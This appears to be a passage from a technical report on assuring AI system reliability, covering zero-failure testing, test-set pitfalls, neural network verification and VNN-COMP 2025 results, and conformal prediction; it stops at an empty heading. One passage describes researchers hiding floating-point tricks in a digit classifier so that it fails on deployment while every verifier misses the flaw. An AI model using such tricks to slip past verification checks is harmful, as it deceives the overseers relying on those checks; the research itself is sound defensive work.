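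Recording how failures become rarer as developers remove bugs, and then extending the trend, is a poor shortcut because rare faults stay hidden long after frequent ones show up. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an experiment in which failures fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six bugs. They found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that waiting for the last one to appear would take 340,000 years. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

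The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. Neural networks trained on the same data would probably also tend to fail on the same inputs.

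Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Many advisory programs fit this description because a computer can run thousands of stored cases overnight, although checking the answers takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging answers now limited what a test could show.

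They also denied having set a single numerical limit for all software, because what a team can show depends on the system and the evidence. Regulators have sometimes set such a limit. UK nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s said that nobody should assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. For some networks and properties, engineers can avoid sampling by proving a bound for every input in a range.

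### Adding other evidence

A zero-failure test does not use what the tester already knows about the system. Bayesian methods start with a stated belief and update it with the test results, and a conservative Bayesian argument assumes the worst case that fits the belief. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an engineer who has examined a system's design and is 95% confident that it has no faults. They conclude that after $n$ hours without failure, the system will probably run for another $10n$ hours without failure, while the test alone would support only another $n$.

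A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Let $P$ be the engineer's confidence that there are no faults, and let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would get through the first $n$ hours. If its failure rate is constant, the chance that the system survives another $10n$ hours is

$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{11}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

The engineer doesn't know $x$, so the conservative choice is the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. That chance is at least 96% when $P$ is 95%, but only about 60% when $P$ is 50%. But an engineer who is 95% confident that the system has no faults already gives it at least a 95% chance of never failing, so the test adds about one percentage point to what the engineer already believed.

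That belief is hard to justify for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby say it requires a thorough understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for AI at present because its workings come from training, not from a design someone can inspect. Setting a limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 also means accepting that the program has faults. The argument works better for a simple rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with such guards and putting the main burden of proof on them. This assumes that the guard can recognise a dangerous output. If it needs AI to do so, as when a car must detect a pedestrian, confidence in the guard is hard to justify for much the same reasons.

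Bloomfield and Rushby would present all this in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence. The case can also make the claim in stages, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft system may need to run for a billion hours without failure over the lifetime of a fleet, but only 100,000 in its first year. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing would cover that year, and each year without failure would support a claim about the next. Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider bootstrapping ethical as long as the first year's risk is tolerable. Bootstrapping also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a software update or a new mix of patients weakens the argument.

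A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will meet its limit. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

Expert judgement has a similar limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that claims about reliability are rarely certain and that engineers should treat their confidence in them formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If the expert is wrong, the system might fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next case could be just over 1%. The expert's 1% doubt contributes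 about a hundred times as much to that figure as the claimed failure rate does.

### How a test can mislead

Developers often run many versions of a program on the same stored cases, called a test set. Suppose they try 20 versions on 2,995 cases, and each version's true error rate is exactly at the limit of one in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. A result that gets worse on new cases is a sign that a version passed by luck. The best correction is a fresh test set that an outside party keeps sealed and uses once. Developers can also divide the 5% by the number of attempts, which for 20 versions raises the number of test cases needed to 5,989. That works only if they learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. If they see which cases went wrong, they can fit the next version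 to those cases.

Cases that resemble each other make a test look larger than it is. If the camera takes 30 pictures of each of 100 patients and the weight program gets all 3,000 right, the error rate appears to be below one in 1,000. But if the program always gets either all of a patient's pictures right or all of them wrong, the test has only 100 cases and can only show that the rate is below about one in 34. When there are failures, they cluster in a few patients, days or cameras. Even when nothing fails, testers can check for this problem by seeing whether errors for the same patient are much more alike than errors for different patients. Taking one picture per patient or counting patients instead of pictures solves it.

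A large test may still include very few people from the group most at risk. Among 2,995 patients without a single failure there may be only 59 on dialysis, and for them the test shows only that the error rate is below 5%. The report should give the number of cases and the upper bound for each group, because percentages alone can hide this problem. The hospital should recruit extra dialysis patients until that group can meet its own limit, then weight the results so that the extra patients don't distort the overall rate. Testing more groups also increases the chance of a false pass. With ten groups at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 50%. Raising the confidence for each group to 99.5% lowers that maximum to 5%, but requires about 77% more cases per group.

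Wrong reference values can make a good program fail. If nurses enter the wrong patient's weight once in 500 times, a test of 2,995 patients will contain about six false failures, and a perfect program would pass only about one time in 400. Reference values may be wrong if two people disagree about the same case or if failures cluster around one set of scales. Rechecking only the failures biases the test in the program's favor, because it can remove failures but never add any. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the successes, without knowing which cases failed. If they recheck 300 successes and find no errors, up to one success in 100 could still be wrong.

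Finally, a supplier can keep testing until the result looks good. Suppose the plan was 2,995 cases without failure, but one case fails, so the supplier continues to 4,742 and passes with one failure. Either test would be valid if planned alone, but together they give a system exactly at the limit two chances to pass, which raises the risk of a false pass from 5% to 7.6%. A third chance, at two failures in about 6,290 cases, raises it to 9.4%. If the supplier can extend the test indefinitely, a system exactly at the limit will eventually pass. A buyer should be suspicious of an unusual number of cases, or a test that ends just as the bound drops below the limit. The buyer should ask for a dated plan, written before the first case, that fixes the number of cases and the failures allowed. If the supplier wants to check the results along the way, the plan should list each check and divide the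 5% risk among them.

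## Proving bounds for every input in a range

Even a test without failures, such as the one with 59 patients, does not rule out errors. For some neural networks, engineers can prove that no input in a stated range leads to an output outside the limit. This is called neural network verification. It is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, which a program can analyse without trying examples.

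The task is to show that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Here $f$ is the network, $X$ is the set of inputs the claim covers, and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. For an automated drug pump, $X$ might be every combination of blood pressure and heart rate within certain ranges, and $Y$ might be every flow rate up to a fixed maximum.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on formal methods for neural networks, lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. A counterexample is an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$, and a single one shows that the claim is false. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true. An unsound verifier may therefore approve a dangerous network. The paper calls a verifier complete if it reports every true property as true. An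 incomplete verifier may fail to confirm that a network is safe when it is.

Suppose a network breaks its limit on 1% of the inputs in $X$. A test on 59 randomly chosen inputs would find none of these failures about 55% of the time, while a sound verifier would never report that the limit had been proved. A proof holds without a confidence level, however often each input occurs, but it covers only the inputs in $X$.

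### Interval propagation on a two-unit network

A very small network can compute the absolute value of a number, which is its size without the minus sign. It uses two rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

If $x$ is −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4, so the sum is 0.4.

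Interval propagation sends a range through the network instead of a single number. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so does $-x$, and each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but loose, because the true output never exceeds 1. The first unit reaches 1 only when $x$ is 1, and the second unit then gives 0. Interval propagation treats the units as if both could reach 1 at once, because it does not account for the fact that they depend on the same $x$. If the limit were 1.5, the network would meet it, but this calculation could not prove that.

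Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first unit always gives 0 and the second gives between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second unit always gives 0 and the first gives between 0 and 1, so the sum is again between 0 and 1. Together, the two halves cover every input and give the exact bound, 0 to 1.

### From the example to real verifiers

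Branch and bound automates this splitting. The program calculates a bound for the whole range. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the program splits the range and calculates a bound for each part. It repeats this until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. With a limit of 0.9, splitting could never produce a proof, but running the network at $x = 1$ would give a counterexample.

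The bound depends on where the program splits the range. If it splits at 0.5 instead of zero, the part from −1 to 0.5 still gives a bound of 1.5. The number of parts also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 parts, which a computer can handle, but doing this for an image with 3,072 inputs would make 10³⁰⁷² parts. For larger networks, verifiers therefore often split on whether a ReLU is on or off instead of splitting the inputs.

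Linear relaxation makes each bound tighter, so that the program needs fewer splits. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines that still depend on $x$. When a unit's input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

$$|x| \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, which gives the exact upper bound without splitting. The lines are still loose in the middle of the range. At $x = 0$, they allow an output of up to 1, but the true output is 0. In a deep network, such gaps can build up from layer to layer until the program has to split.

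Solver-based methods prove a limit by searching for an input that breaks it and showing that none exists. For the limit of 1, the solver looks for an $x$ between −1 and 1 with an output above 1. Each unit is either on, so that its output equals its input, or off, so that its output is 0. If only the first unit is on, the output is $x$, and if only the second is on, it is $-x$. Neither can exceed 1 in this range. Both units can be on, or both off, only at $x = 0$, where the output is 0. No case allows an output above 1, so the limit holds.

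Two ReLU units have four on-off combinations, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver, also described in *DeepSafe* (2017), that avoids checking most of these combinations. The solver works on the linear part of the problem first and handles the ReLUs only as needed, so it can often ignore many of them. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) still calls the exponential growth in cases a major obstacle.

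### Aircraft collision avoidance

The early test case for *Reluplex* was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. The inputs describe the aircraft's situation. Each output corresponds to a possible piece of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest output.

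The networks suit verification because each input has a physical meaning. Engineers can specify a range of distances, speeds and angles, then require that the network never give certain advice for any input in that range. The standard set of problems applies four properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, for a total of 186.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, write that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter did not hold. Random testing could easily have missed some of those violations.

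These properties concern a single piece of advice, so proving them all would not show that two aircraft stay apart. Whether they do depends on how the aircraft move after each turn and what the network advises next. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for this harder problem. Four tools were used on 12 benchmarks to analyse networks together with the physical systems they control.

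### What verifiers could solve in 2025

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verification tools. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, and α,β-CROWN won. It runs on a graphics processor and combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved about 95% of the roughly 2,700 problems on the main track. The table gives its results on some benchmarks, including two from the additional track.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
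|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Images, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
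| Images, one large network (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The time limit was 20 seconds per problem for the sentences and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers. The organisers also capped each benchmark at six hours in total, so a supplier who can run a computer for a week may solve more. For those three image benchmarks, the makers had removed problems that a basic method could already solve, so the shares understate what verifiers can do with an average image.

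How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of parameters. The tool solved every problem for the largest network in the table, but some of those problems varied only a single pixel. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and had only two or three layers, yet the tool left more than a third of their problems undecided. Transformers contain functions that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to enclose between straight lines.

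Most of the image properties are local, which means they cover small changes around one test image. A typical one requires the network to give the same answer when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. ISO/IEC 24029-2 notes that such a guarantee doesn't extend to other images. A global property covers all possible inputs, so it is far more useful to a buyer, but it is harder to state when individual input values, such as pixels, mean nothing alone.

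The next competition was due in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

### False proofs

A verifier is a program that can contain mistakes, and some of the proofs reported in the 2025 competition were false. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contained 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so no correct tool could prove any of them. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA, which came fourth, reported proofs for 18. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark.

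The tools also gave conflicting results on CIFAR-100. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN gave counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems received both answers. One of NNV's methods is statistical and gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice because some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but not on another. When a counterexample had to break the property exactly on the organisers' computer, NNV came first on CIFAR-100. When the scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as false and it came last.

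Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a property holds. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and then searches around the most extreme results. Its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the sentence benchmark, it reported that 816 properties held, but with the small tolerance, 403 of those answers were wrong.

A buyer can check a counterexample by running the network once, but has no equally simple way to check a proof. It helps to get the same result from two verifiers that use different methods, although both could make the same mistake. A better remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is to require tools to output each proof in full so that another program can check it.

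### What a proof leaves open

Even a correct proof shows only that the network has the stated property, and that property may have little to do with giving correct answers. The single-label classifier mentioned earlier would pass every test of whether its label stays the same. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, so a label can stay the same under every small change to an image and still be wrong.

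To prove a tolerance limit, engineers need a formula for the correct output. If $r(x)$ is the correct dose for input $x$, the 10% limit becomes

$$0.9\,r(x) \le f(x) \le 1.1\,r(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

This can work if the network imitates an existing formula or table. One VNN-COMP benchmark checks whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a set margin of a simple linear model. But if the correct dose is whatever a panel of pharmacists agrees on, nobody can write down $r(x)$. The hospital could still prove a weaker property, for example that the recommended dose never rises when kidney function falls and everything else stays the same.

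Real inputs may also fall outside $X$. One competition benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving robot. In the taxiing benchmark, a second network generates the camera image from four numbers, including the aircraft's position and heading. The proof therefore covers only images that this network can generate, and rain on a real lens may produce others. In the sentence benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

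If engineers have proved that the system stays within the tolerance limit for every input in $X$, its error rate is at most the share of inputs that fall outside $X$. A hospital could then show that no more than one dose in 10,000 is out of limit by checking that 29,956 randomly sampled cases all fall inside $X$. This takes as many cases as the test described earlier, but pharmacists don't have to work out the correct dose for any of them. The calculation assumes that the recorded inputs are right. If a patient who weighs 60 kg is recorded as weighing 80 kg, the proof does not show that the dose is within the limit for that patient.

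The deployed network may also calculate differently from the one engineers verified. Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it calculated exactly, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. In a 64-bit format the answer is 1. The order of additions can also change a result, and a graphics processor may change that order from one run to the next.

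Szász and colleagues showed how serious this can be by deliberately hiding such sums in a network that reads handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier set-ups they tried missed both this flaw and another that depended on the order of additions. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes outputs only slightly, so proving a somewhat tighter limit, such as 9.9% instead of 10%, would probably leave enough margin. A supplier who wants a guarantee has to fix the precision, the rounding and the order of operations on the deployed computer, and verify the network under exactly those rules.

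### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives developers a method for choosing and applying formal proofs. Developers model the system, state the requirement mathematically and use a tool to check whether the model meets it. The standard covers four kinds of property: stability (whether the output stays the same when inputs vary), sensitivity (how much the output varies), relevance (which inputs matter most) and reachability (which states a system can reach). All four concern robustness, so a supplier can follow the standard without showing that any output is correct.

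The standard also requires developers to define the network's domain through clear attributes, such as the size and angle of a face in a photograph. Hospitals could use the same attributes to describe $X$. According to the standard, formal methods apply to all types of neural network but can have problems with scale. The undecided transformer problems are evidence of this limitation.

Part 3, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft in December 2025, covers statistical methods. These can explore a wider range of conditions than proofs but cannot rule out every exception. The draft requires developers to set and justify thresholds before they validate the system, and to test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. For the rounding problem, it calls for a statistical check that the network still meets its thresholds when deployment changes the arithmetic or the software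 around it. That check would catch a large drop in performance but would not make an earlier proof valid again.

### When a proof is worth its cost

A proof is most useful for a small network with a few inputs that have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu. A drug pump's controller could fit, since doctors can state which pressures are possible and how fast the drug may flow. The weight program doesn't fit, because nobody can describe every possible picture of a patient in a bed or give a formula for the correct weight in each.

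If the only requirement is that the pump's flow never exceed a maximum, a simple software cap can enforce it without a proof. A proof is worth the effort when the acceptable output depends on the inputs in a way a fixed cap can't express, for example when the pump must slow down whenever blood pressure is above a certain level and rising. Even then, an engineer should first check whether a simple rule could enforce the requirement.

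The tools are becoming easier to obtain. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the winning verifier from a commercial toolbox, a feature available since the company's first 2026 release. The larger expense is the engineers' time spent deciding what to prove. Developers can reduce computing time by planning for verification from the start, using fewer inputs, simple ReLU layers and training methods that make tight bounds easier to calculate.

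Retraining invalidates a proof, just as it invalidates test results. But if the requirement stays the same, engineers can run the verifier again without collecting new cases or asking experts for new reference values. For a small controller that engineers update often, the effort saved may justify the initial work.

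## Giving each output its own error bound

A nurse who sees "80 kg" on the screen can't tell how far off the weight program might be for this patient. The test with 59 patients supports a claim about patients in general, and engineers can't prove a bound because they have no formula for the correct weight. But the program could show an interval, such as "80 kg, between 74 and 86 kg". Conformal prediction is a method for calculating such intervals for any model, even one whose workings nobody understands. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction.

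### Calculating the interval

The hospital first needs calibration cases, which here are patients whose true weight it knows and whose pictures the developers did not use in training. It then takes four steps:

1. Choose the coverage, the share of cases in which the true value should lie inside the interval. The share of misses that this allows is α, so 95% coverage means α = 0.05.
2. Run the program on all $n$ calibration patients and record the size of each error.
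3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use that error as the margin on both sides of every new estimate.

With 99 calibration patients and 95% coverage, the margin is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 6 kg, the interval for a new patient with an estimate of 80 kg is 74 to 86 kg.

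To see why this works, add the new patient's error to the other 99. If nothing sets the new patient apart, that error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case the interval contains the true weight. In general, with $Y$ as the true value and $C$ as the interval:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(Y \in C) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

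The upper bound also requires that no two errors tie.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the 99 patients and the new one would not change the probabilities. It fails if the hospital calibrates on day patients and uses the program at night, when the lighting is worse. As *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains, coverage does not require a correct model, only calibration cases that represent the cases in use. A poor model still reaches 95% coverage, but its intervals are wide. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and no finite margin gives 95% coverage.

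The same steps work for a program that chooses between categories, except that the result is a set of possible answers. Suppose a program gives each possible diagnosis for a skin photograph a score between 0 and 1. The error for a calibration case is 1 minus the score of the correct diagnosis. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8, the set for a new photograph contains every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.2. A photograph scored 0.5 for melanoma, 0.3 for psoriasis and 0.1 for eczema gets the set "melanoma or psoriasis".

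### What the 95% covers

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, report that applied papers sometimes describe conformal intervals as "personalized". This is a mistake because the 95% coverage rate is an average over patients and over possible sets of calibration cases.

Suppose one patient in ten lies under a thick blanket. A margin of 6 kg might capture the true weight of 99% of the other patients but only 59% of those under blankets. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, which meets the required 95%, but the interval misses the true weight of 41% of patients under blankets.

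The hospital can correct this by calibrating separately for each group, so that patients under blankets get a larger margin and the others a smaller one. Each group then has its own 95% guarantee but needs its own calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a related method that groups cases by their correct answer, such as "cancer" or "normal". Nobody knows the correct answer for a new patient, so the program compares each possible answer with a threshold calculated from past cases where that answer was correct.

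Coverage can still be poor for groups the hospital didn't think of. The hospital can look for these groups by measuring coverage on fresh cases, split by features such as age, and reporting the lowest figure. Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest splitting cases by the size of each case's prediction set, which doesn't require anyone to choose a feature. But splitting cases can't guarantee coverage for each person. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), earlier work showed that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data, except through useless solutions such as an interval that contains every possible weight.

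Luck in the choice of calibration patients matters too. Another 99 patients would give a different margin, and therefore different coverage. If errors don't tie, the coverage from one calibration set follows a known distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

The lower brackets mean rounding down. For 99 patients and a 95% target, coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Its average is 95%, but about 44% of calibration sets give lower coverage than that, and about one in 40 gives less than 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

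A hospital that wants protection from an unlucky calibration set can add a confidence level. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows how to build conformal sets as tolerance regions, which work like the tolerance intervals described earlier. With 99 errors, the hospital would use the 98th smallest as its margin instead of the 95th, which makes every patient's interval wider. The chance that this margin covers fewer than 95% of patients is about 3.9%, so the hospital can claim at least 95% coverage with 96% confidence.

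### Comparing the interval with the tolerance limit

The weight program's limit is 10% of the true weight, so an estimate of 80 kg is acceptable if the true weight is between 72.7 and 88.9 kg. A margin of 6 kg gives an interval of 74 to 86 kg, which fits inside that range, so the nurse can use the estimate. For an estimate of 50 kg, the same margin gives 44 to 56 kg, but the acceptable range is only 45.5 to 55.6 kg, so the nurse should use the scales instead of relying on the program alone. If the margin is fixed at 6 kg, the interval extends outside the acceptable range for every estimate below 66 kg.

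A fixed margin is the same for a clear picture and a blurred one. To vary the margin, developers can train the program to forecast its own typical error, then divide each calibration error by its forecast. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) allows any such score, provided it doesn't depend on the calibration data. Suppose the 95th smallest ratio is 2. Each margin is then twice the forecast error, so a clear picture with a forecast error of 2 kg gets a margin of 4 kg, and a blurred one with a forecast error of 5 kg gets 10 kg. If both estimates are 80 kg, the one from the clear picture passes, while the one from the blurred picture, with an interval from 70 to 90 kg, is checked on the scales.

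The overall guarantee does not apply to a group of cases chosen by the width of their intervals. Suppose 80% of patients have intervals narrow enough to pass. Coverage could be 94% for them and 99% for the rest, which still averages 95%. The hospital would then be relying on the program for a group with more misses than it planned for. It can solve this by fixing a cut-off for the forecast error in advance and calibrating only on patients below it. Some misses will do no harm, because an error can exceed the margin and still be within 10%.

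The coverage must also match the limit. The dose program may exceed its limit only once in 10,000 doses, so a 95% interval that fits inside the limit is far from enough. Coverage of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 calibration doses, and with exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them. Having 95% confidence in that coverage requires 29,956 doses, the same number as in the test without failures. Conformal prediction therefore still needs a lot of data to show that errors are very rare, and one huge calibration error can make every interval too wide to use.

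### Bounding a loss of the hospital's choice

Conformal prediction counts a miss as a miss, however serious it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to other losses, such as the share of a tumour that a program fails to mark. The program needs a setting $\lambda$ that makes its output more cautious, for example by marking more of the image. The loss must have a maximum $B$ and must never rise as $\lambda$ rises. The method chooses the smallest setting that satisfies

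$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the $n$ calibration cases. The second term adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, to allow for the case still to come. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. With 99 cases, a maximum loss of 1 and α = 0.05, the calibration losses may add up to no more than 4. If the loss simply counts misses, at most four of the 99 errors may exceed the margin, which makes it the 95th smallest again.

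Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of polyps (growths in the gut). They capped the average share of polyp pixels the program could miss at 10% and calibrated it on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87% in the remaining 781 images, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

Because the loss is an average, it can be 10% even when the program misses a polyp completely. A hospital that mainly fears missing whole polyps should choose a different loss, such as one that equals 1 when the program marks less than half of a polyp and 0 otherwise.

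This flexibility matters for language models because their answers are often free text. Ordinary conformal prediction is enough for multiple-choice questions, since the prediction set is a list of options. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, cite work that applies it to large language models in this way. Free text has no fixed list of options, so the designer has to choose a loss that suits the task. One example in *Conformal Risk Control* bounds a loss based on token-level F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

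Suppose a language model summarises a patient's record and gives each statement a confidence score. The hospital deletes every statement below a threshold and wants to limit the false ones that remain. If the loss is 1 when any false statement remains and 0 otherwise, raising the threshold never increases the loss, so the method works. But raising the threshold can increase the share of remaining statements that are false. If a summary has two true statements and one false one, and the false one has the highest score, deleting the true statements one by one raises the false share from a third to a half and then to 100%.

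The basic method guarantees nothing for losses that can rise like this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, but this can be very cautious. In the example above, the adjusted loss is 100% until the hospital deletes the whole summary.

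*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares that remedy, which adjusts each case's loss, with one that adjusts the average loss. Adjusting the average gives a lower estimate of the risk, but the rule for choosing the setting then lacks the correction for a small sample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two parts. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the chosen setting stable, meaning roughly that one more calibration case can't change it in a harmful way. The second shows that stability keeps the risk under control. Developers can therefore try to show stability directly when the loss sometimes rises.

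### Adjusting the interval as conditions change

All these guarantees weaken when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases, a problem called distribution shift. If a ward starts to receive older patients, the hospital can give more weight to older patients in the calibration data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that such reweighting works only if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same and the hospital can accurately estimate how the mix has changed. Reweighting by age would not help, for example, if new mattresses confused the camera.

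Their own method makes no assumption about the shift. It replaces the fixed α with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.005, $\alpha_t$ falls by 0.475 percentage points after a miss, which widens the next interval. It rises by 0.025 points after each success, so it takes 19 successes to offset one miss. A larger step size reacts faster to a shift but makes the interval widths vary more.

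Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would vary from day to day, with a target of 90% coverage. They measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time. A fixed α left coverage far from the target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks they examined.

Over $T$ cases, the share of misses differs from the target by no more than

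$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the values above and a starting $\alpha_1$ of 5%, the bound is 191/$T$. After 1,000 patients, that is 19 percentage points, so the guarantee still allows 24% of intervals to miss. The bound falls to one point after 19,100 patients, or almost four years at 100 a week. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal prediction, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of cases.

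A program can meet its error target over a year and still have a very bad week. Suppose it has done well for months and $\alpha_t$ has risen to 20%, so the intervals are narrow. Then the new mattresses arrive and the camera misjudges every patient. Up to 43 intervals in a row can miss before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero. The interval then becomes infinitely wide and the nurse has to use the scales. A 5% rate allows 260 misses among 5,200 patients in a year, and 43 is about a sixth of that, so the yearly figure could still be exactly on target. The hospital should therefore also count misses over short periods and set a number at which staff stop using the program.

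The update rule also needs the true value for each case, but a hospital that weighed every patient would no longer need the camera. It could weigh a random sample of patients and update only after those, though the method would then adjust more slowly. If it updated only on patients whose estimates nurses doubted, the intervals would be too wide.

### How people decide with prediction sets

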